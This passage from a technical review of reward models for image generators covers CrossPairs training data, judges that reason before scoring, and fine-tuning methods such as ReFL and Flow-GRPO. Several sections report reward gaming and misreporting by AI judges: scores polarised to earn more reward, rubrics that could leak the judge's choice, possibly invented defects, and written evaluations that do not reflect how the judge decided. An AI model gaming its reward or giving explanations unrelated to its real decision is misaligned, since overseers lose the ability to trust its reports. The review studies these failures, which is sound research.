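Here $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, where $r$, called the rank, limits how much the correction can change. Su and colleagues tried ranks of 8 and 2, and fully training the last four layers instead of the last nine. Each option preserved slightly more visual understanding but predicted preferences slightly less well, and none came close to the original model.

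*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model that uses LoRA to preserve Qwen2.5-VL-7B's existing knowledge. Su and colleagues' results suggest that LoRA alone would not protect that knowledge much. However, the reward model's training pairs are about spatial accuracy, and they may do more than LoRA to preserve its spatial understanding.

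The second method, weight merging, averages the weights of the original model and the fine-tuned one:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{tuned}}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the original model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Su and colleagues hoped that a value in between would combine the strengths of both, but preference accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 1$. Visual accuracy fell below a straight line between the two models' scores, and was especially poor when $\lambda$ was small. The regression layer may be partly responsible. The original model has none, so every merged model used the layer trained with the fine-tuned weights, and that layer received input unlike anything in its training.

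The third method, calibration, drops the regression layer. It trains the probability of "Yes" directly, by putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities for the preferred and the rejected image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{yes}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(p_w - p_l)\big]$$

This approach protected visual understanding best of the three. Accuracy on the visual tests stayed near its original level early on and declined only mildly afterwards, but preference accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower than with the regression layer.

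Su and colleagues attribute the 2-point deficit to the limits this method places on training. One limit comes from the formula. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can't exceed 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is only 0.73. The formula therefore can't give the human choice a probability above 73%, and the loss can't fall below 0.31, however confident the model is. A regression layer doesn't have this limit. A version that used the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits wouldn't either, because that difference can be any size, but Su and colleagues did not try one. The deficit may therefore come from this particular formula rather than from judging in words.

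### Pairs that share an image

Su and colleagues concluded that the data was the main problem. Their solution, CrossPairs, uses the same format for training as their test, with one correct and one incorrect caption for each image. A short derivation shows why this helps.

Split the score into two parts. The first, $a(y)$, is the average score of image $y$ over all prompts, which captures whatever the model likes about the image regardless of the prompt. The second, $m(x,y)$, is the remainder, which depends on the prompt:

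$$a(y) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[r(x,y)\big], \qquad m(x,y) = r(x,y) - a(y)$$

For an ordinary preference pair, with one prompt and two images, the gap that enters the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \big[a(y_w) - a(y_l)\big] + \big[m(x,y_w) - m(x,y_l)\big]$$

The first bracket alone can make the loss small. Suppose the preferred image is sharp, with $a = 3$, and the other is blurred, with $a = 1$. The gap is already 2 and the loss is down to 0.13, even if the model can't tell which image fits the prompt. Because the loss is so low, further training does little to teach the model to judge that fit.

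For a CrossPair, with one image and two captions, the image-only part is the same on both sides and cancels:

$$r(x_w,y) - r(x_l,y) = \big[a(y) + m(x_w,y)\big] - \big[a(y) + m(x_l,y)\big] = m(x_w,y) - m(x_l,y)$$

The model can lower this loss only by scoring the correct caption higher for that image. It learns nothing from CrossPairs about which images people find attractive, so the training data still needs ordinary preference pairs.

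The cancellation doesn't rule out every shortcut. A model could still favour captions that sound more natural, without using the image, because that preference is part of $m$. Some of the data, such as ColorSwap, guards against this. ColorSwap contains pairs of images whose captions differ only in which object has which colour, so each caption is correct for one image and wrong for the other.

Su and colleagues made CrossPairs from five existing datasets, without new images or human labels.

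| Source | How the wrong caption differs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Attributes swapped between objects | 8,750 | 5.6% |
| SpatialSense | Spatial relation reversed | 9,712 | 6.2% |
| VSR | Spatial relation reversed | 6,664 | 4.2% |
| TallyQA | Count changed by one | 10,318 | 6.6% |
| ColorSwap | Colours exchanged | 2,000 | 1.3% |
| ImageRewardDB | Ordinary human preference pairs | 119,765 | 76.2% |

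They trained Qwen3-2B with a regression layer on this mix and compared it with the version trained on preference pairs alone.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Preference pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Average of visual tests | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| WhatsUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| CVBench, counting | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
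| CVBench, relations | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |

CrossPairs restored the visual average without lowering preference accuracy. Counting ended well above its original level, but one of the two position tests fell even further than it had without CrossPairs. With SmolVLM2, CrossPairs recovered a little over half of the loss, raising the visual average from 69.4% to 73.6%.

Some improvement on the visual tests was expected, since they have the same format as the new training data. MJ-Bench is a better check. It has ordinary pairs of generated images, with human labels for which image fits the prompt. CrossPairs raised accuracy on MJ-Bench from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy on prompts about actions also rose, from 61.5% to 68.4%, although none of the wrong captions had been written to test actions.

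To test whether the format mattered or only the extra data, Su and colleagues also trained a version on the same five datasets in their original question-and-answer form, with the ordinary next-word loss. Its visual average was 82.2%, and it predicted 65.2% of human preferences. More than half of the recovery therefore came from the visual material, and the paired format added the rest.

### Effects on generated images

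A reward model can improve a generator's output without training the generator. In best-of-$n$ selection, the generator makes $n$ images for a prompt, and the one with the highest score from the reward model is kept. Su and colleagues measured the results with GenEval, which checks whether images contain the right objects, colours, positions and numbers.

With 50 images per prompt, the reward model with CrossPairs reached 64.5% on the generator SD-Turbo, compared with 62.4% for HPSv3, the next best. On FLUX.1-Schnell it reached 78.1%, compared with 75.7% for the runner-up, plain CLIP. With only four or eight images to choose from, the differences were within sampling noise. The version without CrossPairs was usually only slightly worse, and on at least one generator it was no worse.

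The two versions differed much more clearly in reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the DiffusionNFT algorithm, using prompts from Pick-a-Pic. With the CrossPairs reward model, its GenEval score reached 61.5% after 50 iterations. With the version trained only on preference pairs, the score fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. Both fine-tuned models scored 6.42 on a measure of visual appeal.

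One likely reason for the contrast is that best-of-$n$ can only choose among images the generator already makes, while reinforcement learning keeps pushing the generator towards whatever scores well. As training continues, a small flaw in the reward can become a consistent fault in the generator's images. After training with HPSv3, for example, the generator produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when the prompt asked for a flat vector logo on a white one.

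These gains may be larger than a practitioner would see. Su and colleagues ran the generator with only 10 steps per image and without guidance, a technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely. They chose these settings because poor starting images leave more room for improvement.

### How much of this applies to generative reward models?

HPSv3 and the model that Su and colleagues trained with CrossPairs are both regression models, so their study shows that preference training can damage a vision-language model with a regression layer, and that better data can repair most of the damage. The study's only support for the generative read-out is the calibration experiment, in which training the probability of "Yes" preserved most of the model's visual understanding.

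Training a model to judge in words doesn't guarantee that it keeps its understanding. UnifiedReward, which writes its ratings as text, averaged 77.2% on the visual tests, slightly below the 78.4% of the regression model trained without CrossPairs. Su and colleagues did not test the model UnifiedReward started from, so we can't tell how much it lost in training. UnifiedReward can give only whole-number ratings, which may hide finer distinctions that it makes.

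No one has yet reported training the probability of "Yes" on CrossPairs, which would combine the two approaches. Su and colleagues expect CrossPairs to help generative models too, since what a model learns from each pair doesn't depend on how its score is read out, but they leave the experiment to future work.

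## Does reasoning before scoring improve the reward?

CrossPairs make a reward model attend to the image by changing its training data. Another approach changes how the model judges. The model writes down what to check, checks it, and only then gives a score. Supporters of this approach claim it makes the score more accurate.

When the reasons come first, the probability of verdict $v$ for input $s$ is a sum over the possible explanations $e$:

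$$p(v \mid s) = \sum_{e} p(e \mid s)\; p(v \mid e, s)$$

A program can't sum the probability of a verdict over every possible explanation, so it samples one explanation and uses the verdict that follows. An accurate explanation gives the model useful information for its verdict. But a second explanation might lead to a different verdict for the same image, which adds noise to the reward.

### One image, from rubric to score

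*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced the Thinking Reward Model, which is built from Qwen3.5-9B and judges one image at a time. For example, it might receive the prompt "two red mugs to the left of a blue teapot" and an image that shows the mugs on the right.

The model begins with a rubric of yes/no questions, typically 8 to 14. Most come from the prompt, such as whether there are exactly two mugs, whether both are red, and whether they stand to the left of the teapot. A few cover beauty and technical quality, such as whether the handles are well formed. The model then answers each question with 1 or 0, using 0 when it is unsure. Here the position question gets 0 and the others get 1. Next it writes a short summary for each of three dimensions (fit to the prompt, aesthetics and technical quality). Finally it gives a score from 0 to 10, where 5 means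 partly usable and 8 means usable with minor defects. This image might get 5.5.

VisionReward also uses yes/no questions, but it uses the same 61 for every image and adds up the answers with fixed weights. The Thinking Reward Model generates new questions each time and then generates the final score itself, so the score can reflect a fault that the questions missed. However, the questions depend on the image as well as the prompt, so two images made from the same prompt may be scored on different questions. The score also need not follow from the answers.

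The training data consists of about 20,000 image-generation cases and 28,000 image-editing cases. A teacher model drafted the rubrics, and human experts reviewed them for gaps, repetition and questions that nobody could answer by looking at the images. The teacher then answered the questions and proposed scores, which the experts calibrated. For image generation, one teacher's scores barely distinguished images of similar quality, so Bai and colleagues added scores from other models.

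They turned these cases into three types of training task: writing a rubric, scoring an image against a given rubric, and doing the whole evaluation. They trained the model on all three together in one stage of supervised fine-tuning.

### How the judge's own reward can polarise its scores

Supervised training presents each image separately, so it gives the judge little practice at telling a good image from a slightly better one. Bai and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning on about 4,000 preference pairs, with the judge as the policy. The judge evaluates each image in a pair eight times, without seeing the two together. GRPO then trains the judge using a reward for each of the 16 evaluations.

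They first tried a reward based on the Bradley-Terry model. Let $a_i$ be the score in the $i$-th evaluation of the preferred image and $b_j$ the score in the $j$-th evaluation of the rejected one, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each pair of evaluations gets the value

$$M_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a_i - b_j - m}{\tau}\right)$$

where the margin $m$ is the gap that the researchers want and the temperature $\tau$ controls how steeply the value rises. An evaluation's reward is its average $M_{ij}$ over the eight evaluations of the other image.

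With a margin of 0.05 and an illustrative temperature of 0.1, the reward is $\sigma(1.5)$, or 0.82, if the preferred image scores 0.2 above the rejected one. If the gap widens to 0.6, the reward is $\sigma(5.5)$, or nearly 1. The judge ranks the images correctly in both cases, but it gets a higher reward for exaggerating the difference. The slope of the reward, $M_{ij}(1-M_{ij})/\tau$, shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, and GRPO can magnify small differences in reward when it divides by the standard deviation, so only the ends of the scale stop the scores from moving apart.

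Bai and colleagues observed this and call it score polarisation. It makes the judge a poor source of rewards. Two good images that differ slightly should get scores such as 7.5 and 8, but a judge that has learned to use mainly the extremes may give both a 10, and a policy learns nothing from such a tie.

Their replacement, Pairwise Dual-Group Relative Policy Optimization (PD-GRPO), compares each score with the average for the other image, $\bar a$ or $\bar b$, and gives a reward of 1 or 0:

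$$r(a_i) = \mathbb{1}\big[a_i - \bar b > m\big], \qquad r(b_j) = \mathbb{1}\big[\bar a - b_j > m\big]$$

Bai and colleagues used a margin of 0.05 for image generation and 0 for editing. Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the rejected image averages 0.50. An evaluation earns 0 if it gives the preferred image 0.52, and 1 if it gives it 0.60 or 0.95, so raising the score from 0.60 to 0.95 doesn't increase the reward. Once all 16 evaluations clear the margin, their rewards are equal and the pair has no further effect on training. (A small bonus for correct formatting doesn't change this.) The method removes the incentive to exaggerate scores, but doesn't penalise a score that is already extreme. The paper's evidence that it works is a plot of the score distributions under the two rewards.

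### What the accuracy figures measure

Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2) and GenAI-Bench measure how often a judge agrees with human preferences. The table gives results for text-to-image pairs. Bai and colleagues' main figures leave out pairs that the judge scored equally, while a second set counts each tie as half right.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | After supervised training | After PD-GRPO |
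|---|---|---|---|
| MMRB2, ties left out | 59.4 | 65.8 | 67.9 |
| MMRB2, ties half right | 53.5 | 62.8 | 63.9 |
| GenAI-Bench, ties left out | 58.9 | 70.1 | 71.2 |
| GenAI-Bench, ties half right | 54.6 | 67.7 | 68.4 |

Supervised training brought most of the gain. The treatment of ties also matters, because the final model still gave equal scores to 20.7% of the MMRB2 pairs, down from 56.6% before training. HPSv3, which produces a continuous score without writing any text, reached 60.2% on MMRB2 and 70.8% on GenAI-Bench. It should rarely produce a tie, so the fairer comparison is with the figures that count a tie as half right. On those figures, the Thinking Reward Model is 3.7 points ahead of HPSv3 on MMRB2 and 2.4 points behind on GenAI-Bench.

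These results also don't isolate the effect of reasoning. The trained model had the benefit of 48,000 scored cases, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same cases to score without reasoning first.

### Switching the reasoning off

In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained UnifiedReward to reason at length before choosing between two outputs, and named the resulting model UnifiedReward-Think.

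Wang and colleagues first trained the model on 5,000 pairs of generated images, using reasoning GPT-4o had written when it made the same choice as people. This taught the model the format but lowered its accuracy on GenAI-Bench's images from 70.9% to 68.6%. The model then wrote its own reasoning for a much larger set of image and video pairs, and they fine-tuned it on the attempts that ended in the right choice. They used the pairs it got wrong for GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right choice and another 1 for the right format.

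They also tested the finished model when it answered directly, and trained another version of UnifiedReward by GRPO without any reasoning.

| Accuracy (%) | UnifiedReward | GRPO without reasoning | UnifiedReward-Think, answering directly | UnifiedReward-Think, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench, images | 70.9 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 72.5 |
| GenAI-Bench, videos | 77.2 | 78.4 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
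| VideoGen-Reward | 79.3 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| VLRewardBench | 67.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 | 73.8 |

Reasoning before scoring gave the best result on every test, but by only 0.6 or 0.7 points over the same model answering directly. When the model wrote no reasons, it kept at least half of the improvement on each test, and nearly nine tenths on two of them. Training the model to reason therefore seems to matter more than having it reason when it scores. The version trained without reasoning did worse, but it also missed the fine-tuning on correct attempts, so it had less training overall.

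On VLRewardBench, nearly all the benefit came from questions about hallucination, where accuracy rose from 58.1% to 72.7%. On questions that require reasoning, it rose only from 65.1% to 66.0%. The training may have improved the model's visual perception more than its reasoning.

RewardDance reports a similar result. Wu and colleagues added written reasoning to the reward model's training data and then used the model to train the image generator Seedream-3.0. In human evaluations of how well the generator's images matched their prompts, its score was 83.6 out of 100, compared with 81.6 without the added reasoning. But during the generator's training, the program read the probability of "yes" before the reward model wrote any reasons, so the reasons could have helped only through their effect on the reward model's weights.

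### Explanations recovered from preferences

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, treat the explanation that a preference label lacks as a hidden variable and use a standard lower bound on the sum at the start of this section:

$$\log p(v \mid s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim q}\big[\log p(v \mid e, s)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(e \mid s, v)\,\|\,p(e \mid s)\big)$$

Here $q$ generates explanations given which output people preferred. The expectation is high when those explanations lead to the same preference. The KL term is small when the judge would generate similar explanations without being given the preference.

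The teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives two images and the human choice between them, then writes a comparison with scores from 1 to 4 on each criterion. To filter the comparisons, the teacher rereads each one without the human choice and picks the preferred image. About 72% of comparisons pass, meaning the pick matches the human choice. An 8-billion-parameter model then learns to write comparisons without being given the human choice. The teacher also rewrites its comparisons as critiques of single images, so that the smaller model can score one image at a time.

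Training raised the smaller model's score on MMRB2's text-to-image pairs from 59.4% to 64.2%, about the same as its teacher's 64.1%. A copy trained on explanations that the teacher wrote without being given the human choices scored 57.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to their method of producing explanations. However, both copies wrote explanations and only one had learned from human labels, so the comparison may mainly show that the labels are valuable.

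The filter checks that an explanation points to the right image, but not that it describes the images truthfully. Each explanation names a winner on every criterion, so a teacher that knows the answer could invent a defect in the losing image and still pass. In the *VL-GENRM* experiments, justifications written by a model that knew the answer lowered accuracy. They didn't lower it here, and the filter may be one reason.

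Reinforcement learning with RationalRewards raised FLUX.1-dev's score on UniGenBench++, a test of prompt following, from 61.0 to 70.3. Using the untrained teacher as judge raised it to 66.5, while MultiReward, which returns a number and no text, lowered it to 60.1. RationalRewards did better than its larger teacher even though the two are equally accurate on MMRB2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the untrained model's scores, which may differ considerably for images of similar quality when the model is queried repeatedly. They say preference training makes the scores more stable.

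Unlike a score alone, a written critique can help improve the instruction for a second attempt. RationalRewards can propose such a revision when an edited image scores below 3 on any criterion. For the editor FLUX.1 Kontext, these revisions raised the ImgEdit-Bench score from 3.52 to 4.01, while reinforcement learning raised it to 3.84. On GEdit-Bench, reinforcement learning did slightly better, scoring 7.37 against 7.23 for revision.

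### Rewarding the reasons themselves

PD-GRPO rewards the judge for its scores, and UnifiedReward-Think's training rewards it for its choices. Neither checks whether the reasons are any good. Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, added such a check for a judge, Proxy-GRM, that compares two answers to a question about a picture. The judge writes a rubric, assesses both answers against it and names the better one. A separate model, the proxy, then receives the question, the picture, the answers and the rubric, and makes its own choice. The judge's reward is

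$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{proxy}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{format}}$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is +1 if the judge chose correctly and −1 if not, $r_{\text{proxy}}$ does the same for the proxy's choice, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a correctly formatted answer. A right choice with a rubric that misleads the proxy earns 0.5, and a right choice with a rubric that guides it well earns 2.5.

The proxy reward raised accuracy on VLRewardBench from 72.2% to 75.2%, a gain of about 38 of the 1,247 pairs. It added 0.3 points on a second benchmark and nothing on a third. Qiu and colleagues also gave the rubrics to models that had played no part in the training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 36.9% on VLRewardBench with its own rubrics, 52.3% with rubrics from a judge trained without the proxy, and 54.1% with rubrics from Proxy-GRM. Ordinary training on verdicts had therefore already made the rubrics much more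 useful to other models, and the proxy reward added a little more.

A rubric can be useful to the proxy without being a fair test of the answers, though. The judge sees both answers before it writes the rubric, so the criteria could give away its choice, for example by requiring a detail that only one answer mentions. The proxy would then pick that answer, and the judge would be rewarded.

Qiu and colleagues found that Proxy-GRM reached 75.2% with a proxy trained only to imitate a teacher's evaluations, but 73.4% when the same proxy was trained further with reinforcement learning on its verdicts. UnifiedReward-Think likewise made a worse proxy than a version of UnifiedReward without that training. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded only for its verdict can learn to write evaluations that don't reflect how it decided, which is relevant to every judge in this section.

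Work on judges of text supports rewarding both the explanation and the verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a judge trained to match human verdicts and checklists made from human explanations. With Qwen3-14B, its average accuracy on two benchmarks was 82.9%, compared with 76.8% for the baseline. Rewarding the explanation alone led the judge to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

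### Learning from reasons without writing them

Writing reasons slows training. Even a brief rationale raises UnifiedReward's time per judgement from about 1 second to 3, according to Wang and colleagues. Like Xu and colleagues, Bai and colleagues hide some of the delay by scoring one batch while the generator makes the next. If a batch takes $t_g$ seconds to generate and $t_r$ to judge, the time for $K$ batches is ideally

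$$T = t_g + t_r + (K-1)\max(t_g, t_r)$$

instead of $K(t_g + t_r)$. With ten batches, 6 seconds of generation and 4 of judging, this cuts 100 seconds to 64. If judging takes 12 seconds, the total falls from 180 to 126, but the generator spends half its time waiting. The judge also still needs its own processors.

Joint Reward Modeling avoids the problem by using explanations only in training. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 write critiques for 200,000 edited images. Their model learns to rank images and to write the critiques at the same time, with the loss

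$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$ is a version of the Bradley-Terry loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the next-word loss on the critique, and $\alpha$ is 0.7.

Yang and colleagues tested what the text contributes by changing it while keeping the images and preference labels fixed. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on EditReward-Bench and, where they measured it, how much an image editor improved on two benchmarks after training with that model.

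| Text in training | Accuracy (%) | Editor's gain, GEdit-Bench | Editor's gain, ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | +0.82 | +0.23 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3 | +0.89 | +0.32 |
| Critiques shuffled between images | 68.3 | +0.49 | +0.15 |
| Critiques written without the assigned score | 84.0 | – | – |
| Critiques written to fit the assigned score | 85.1 | +1.00 | +0.50 |

Neutral captions, which describe the edit without judging it, produced about half of the gain in accuracy. Shuffled critiques did serious harm, so the benefit can't come simply from having more text. Giving GPT-5 the score it was explaining made little difference. Three repeated training runs of the editor gave similar gains (0.95 and 0.48 on average), so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

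This is the best-controlled evidence in the section, and it supports using reasoning as a training signal. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether writing the critique before scoring would help further, but comparisons across papers suggest that any advantage is small. On EditReward-Bench, the Thinking Reward Model scored 77.3% and Joint Reward Modeling scored 85.1%. (Both papers list the same results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so the test appears to be the same.) On MMRB2's image edits, RationalRewards reached 70.3% and Joint Reward Modeling 69.3%. Both started from Qwen3-VL-8B, but only RationalRewards writes before it scores. This second comparison is suggestive at most, because the training data differed and the test procedures apparently did too. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.7% in one paper and 41.9% in the other.

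### Do the written reasons determine the score?

A judge may write sensible reasons and still base its score on something else. UnifiedReward-Think scores each output on several dimensions and adds up the results. Wang and colleagues argue that a correct choice therefore implies sound reasoning, but this claim is too strong, because the judge could fit the dimension scores to a choice it has already made.

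*RFEval* (2026) proposes a stricter test for reasoning models in general. A researcher appends an argument for another conclusion and has the model continue from there. The model counts as faithful on that example only if its reasoning agrees with its answer both with and without the argument, and the argument changes the position taken in the reasoning or the answer. For the mugs and the teapot, one could add a passage arguing that the mugs do stand on the left. If neither the reasoning that followed nor the score changed, the passage had no influence, and the model would not count as faithful on that example.

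*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) evaluates the reasons four vision-language models give when judging whether images are persuasive. Supervised training on written reasoning raised the average score for how well the reasons fit the image from 61.5% to 79.3%, and the rate at which they agreed with the decision from 90.3% to 99.1%. But sensitivity, which measures how much the decision depends on the stated reasons, fell from 75.1% to 65.7%. After GRPO training, it was 59.2%.

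The task differs from scoring generated images, and the study didn't test any of the reward models above. But the models it tested received the same kinds of training as these judges, and their explanations became more convincing even as their decisions depended less on those explanations. Near-perfect agreement between a critique and its score is therefore poor evidence that the critique produced the score.

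## How does the reward change an image generator during fine-tuning?

A training algorithm uses the reward model's scores to update the generator's weights. ReFL, Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT do this in different ways and have different requirements for the reward model.

### From noise to image

Most current image generators are diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. They usually work on a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that represents the image. A separate network, the decoder, converts the finished latent into pixels.

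In pretraining, a program adds noise to real images and the network learns to undo it. Let $z_0$ be the latent of a real image, $\epsilon$ random noise of the same size, and $t$ a noise level from 0 to 1. The program mixes the two and computes a target called the velocity, which points from the image towards the noise:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \epsilon - z_0$$

The network sees the noisy latent $z_t$, the noise level and the prompt $x$, and learns to predict the velocity:

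$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(z_t, t, x) - v\big\|^2$$

To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and repeatedly takes a small step of size $h$ against the predicted velocity:

$$z_{t-h} = z_t - h\,v_\theta(z_t, t, x)$$

With 40 equal steps, $h$ is 0.025. (Older diffusion models predict the noise instead of the velocity, but they also remove it step by step.) The program can also jump straight to an estimate of the finished latent:

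$$\hat z_0 = z_t - t\,v_\theta(z_t, t, x)$$

Suppose one number in the latent should be 0.8 and the noise there is −0.4. Halfway through, the network's input is 0.2. If it correctly predicts a velocity of −1.2, the estimate is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. But early in the process, many different images are consistent with the noisy latent, so the network predicts roughly their average and the estimate is blurry.

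Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to produce a well-rewarded answer by raising the probabilities of that answer's tokens. A flow model doesn't readily provide a probability for a finished image, so researchers had to find other ways to use the reward to update the weights.

### ReFL sends gradients through the reward model

Xu and colleagues introduced Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL) together with ImageReward. ReFL takes the reward's gradient with respect to the image and uses the chain rule to find how to change the generator's weights to raise the reward.

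Researchers first tested when an unfinished image is worth scoring by using ImageReward to score the estimated final image at each step of a 40-step generation process. Every estimate scored low up to step 15. Better images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad.

ReFL therefore picks a random step between 30 and 40. The program runs all the earlier steps without storing the information needed for gradients. It stores that information only for the chosen step, jumps to the estimated final image, decodes it and scores it. For a flow model with decoder $D$ and a positive weight $\lambda$, the loss and its gradient are

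$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReFL}} = -\lambda\, R\big(x, D(\hat z_0)\big), \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ReFL}} = -\lambda \left(\frac{\partial \hat z_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat z_0} R\big(x, D(\hat z_0)\big)$$

The last factor measures how much each number in the latent affects the reward, and the factor before it measures how much each weight affects those numbers. Xu and colleagues found that training only on the final step was unstable and gave bad results. They kept training on ordinary captioned images as well, which slowed overfitting to the reward.

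A related method, DRaFT, scores the finished image instead of a one-step estimate and sends gradients back through the sampling steps. Storing every step takes a lot of memory, so some versions send gradients back through only the last few. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports that one variant trains about twice as fast as ReFL.

ReFL needs a differentiable reward, which rules out scores parsed from written text and counts returned by an object detector. It also backpropagates through the reward model, so it needs the model's weights and enough memory for them. A commercial model that returns only text can't supply the gradient. *FewStepRL* (2026) notes that the backward pass also goes through the decoder.

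In return, ReFL's gradient shows which way to change every number in the latent, while the other two methods get one number per image. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) considers such gradients less noisy than trial-and-error updates when the reward is differentiable. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), which proposes a competing method, warns that they also carry a higher risk of reward hacking. Both points are plausible, since a gradient gives the direction that raises the score fastest, whether or not a person would see an improvement. RewardDance still uses ReFL, and *CRAFT* (2026) uses a single-step version to teach a generator to reproduce particular people and objects from reference pictures.

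### Flow-GRPO makes each step a gamble

GRPO compares several outputs for the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. To apply it to a flow model, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, had to give the generator probabilities that training could raise or lower. A normal flow model has no such probabilities during sampling. Different starting noise produces different images, but that noise determines every later step.

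Their solution adds fresh noise at every step. Added carelessly, it would spoil the image, so the program also removes a little more of the noise already there. The network's estimate of that noise is $\hat\epsilon_\theta = z_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$, and the new step is

$$z_{t-h} = \underbrace{z_t - h\,v_\theta - \frac{h\,\eta_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon_\theta}_{m_\theta} \;+\; \eta_t\sqrt{h}\;\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is fresh random noise and $\eta_t$ sets its strength. Liu and colleagues prove that, with infinitely small steps, the two changes balance, so the latents at every noise level have the same distribution as in the original generator, although each latent takes a random path.

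The next latent now follows a bell curve centred on $m_\theta$, with a known width. The program can therefore compute the probability density of the step it took:

$$\log p_\theta(z_{t-h} \mid z_t, x) = -\frac{\|z_{t-h} - m_\theta\|^2}{2\,\eta_t^2\,h} + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the centre for one number was 0.50 and random noise changed the number to 0.56. Training moves the centre towards 0.56 if the finished image is better than the others in its group, and away from 0.56 if it is worse.

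The full objective uses the ratio $\rho$ between the step's probability under the current weights and its probability under the weights that generated the image. For $G$ images with $T$ steps each, training maximises

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A_i\Big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of image $i$ within its group. The clipping limits how far one batch can move the generator. If $\delta$ were 0.2, a good step would earn nothing more once it had become 20% more likely than before. The KL penalty also becomes simple to compute, because it reduces to a weighted squared difference between the velocities of the current and starting models.

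Generating images is the slow part of training, so Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps during training and the usual 40 afterwards. This made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Cutting to 5 steps brought no consistent further gain. The generator explored slowly when there was too little noise, while too much noise degraded the images so badly that they earned no reward.

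The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three separate rewards. An object detector checked whether images matched GenEval prompts, a text-recognition reward checked the writing in images, and PickScore estimated human preference. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, and accuracy on written text rose from 0.59 to 0.92. With a KL penalty, a separate measure of image quality fell only slightly, from 4.07 to 4.01. Without the penalty, it fell to 2.77, while the GenEval score was the same.

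The generator trained on the same kind of prompts and checks that GenEval uses for testing, so its score of 0.95 partly reflects training for the test. Some of the skill still carried over to larger numbers of objects. After training on prompts for two to four objects, the generator drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. But the two largest gains came from rule-based checks, so they show what the algorithm can do with a reliable reward and are little evidence of how well a vision-language judge would work.

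Flow-GRPO works with any method of getting a score from the judge. During training, it generates images with fewer denoising steps and added noise, so the images the judge scores are rougher than the ones users will see.

The method also gives every step the same advantage. An early step that set the layout and a late one that sharpened the fur get equal credit for a good picture of a dog. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO, many of which address this problem. DenseGRPO, for example, scores the estimated final image at each step and credits the step with the change in score. In the survey's comparison with Flow-GRPO, it raised the GenEval score from 0.71 to 0.74. But scoring every step with a large vision-language judge would take a lot of compute, and the early estimates are the blurred images that ImageReward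 couldn't tell apart.

### Small differences can count as much as large ones

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify trivial differences, which matters a great deal for learned rewards. Suppose the generator makes four images for one prompt, and the judge gives them rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma_R = \sqrt{\frac{(-0.3)^2 + (-0.1)^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.3^2}{4}} = \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.224$$

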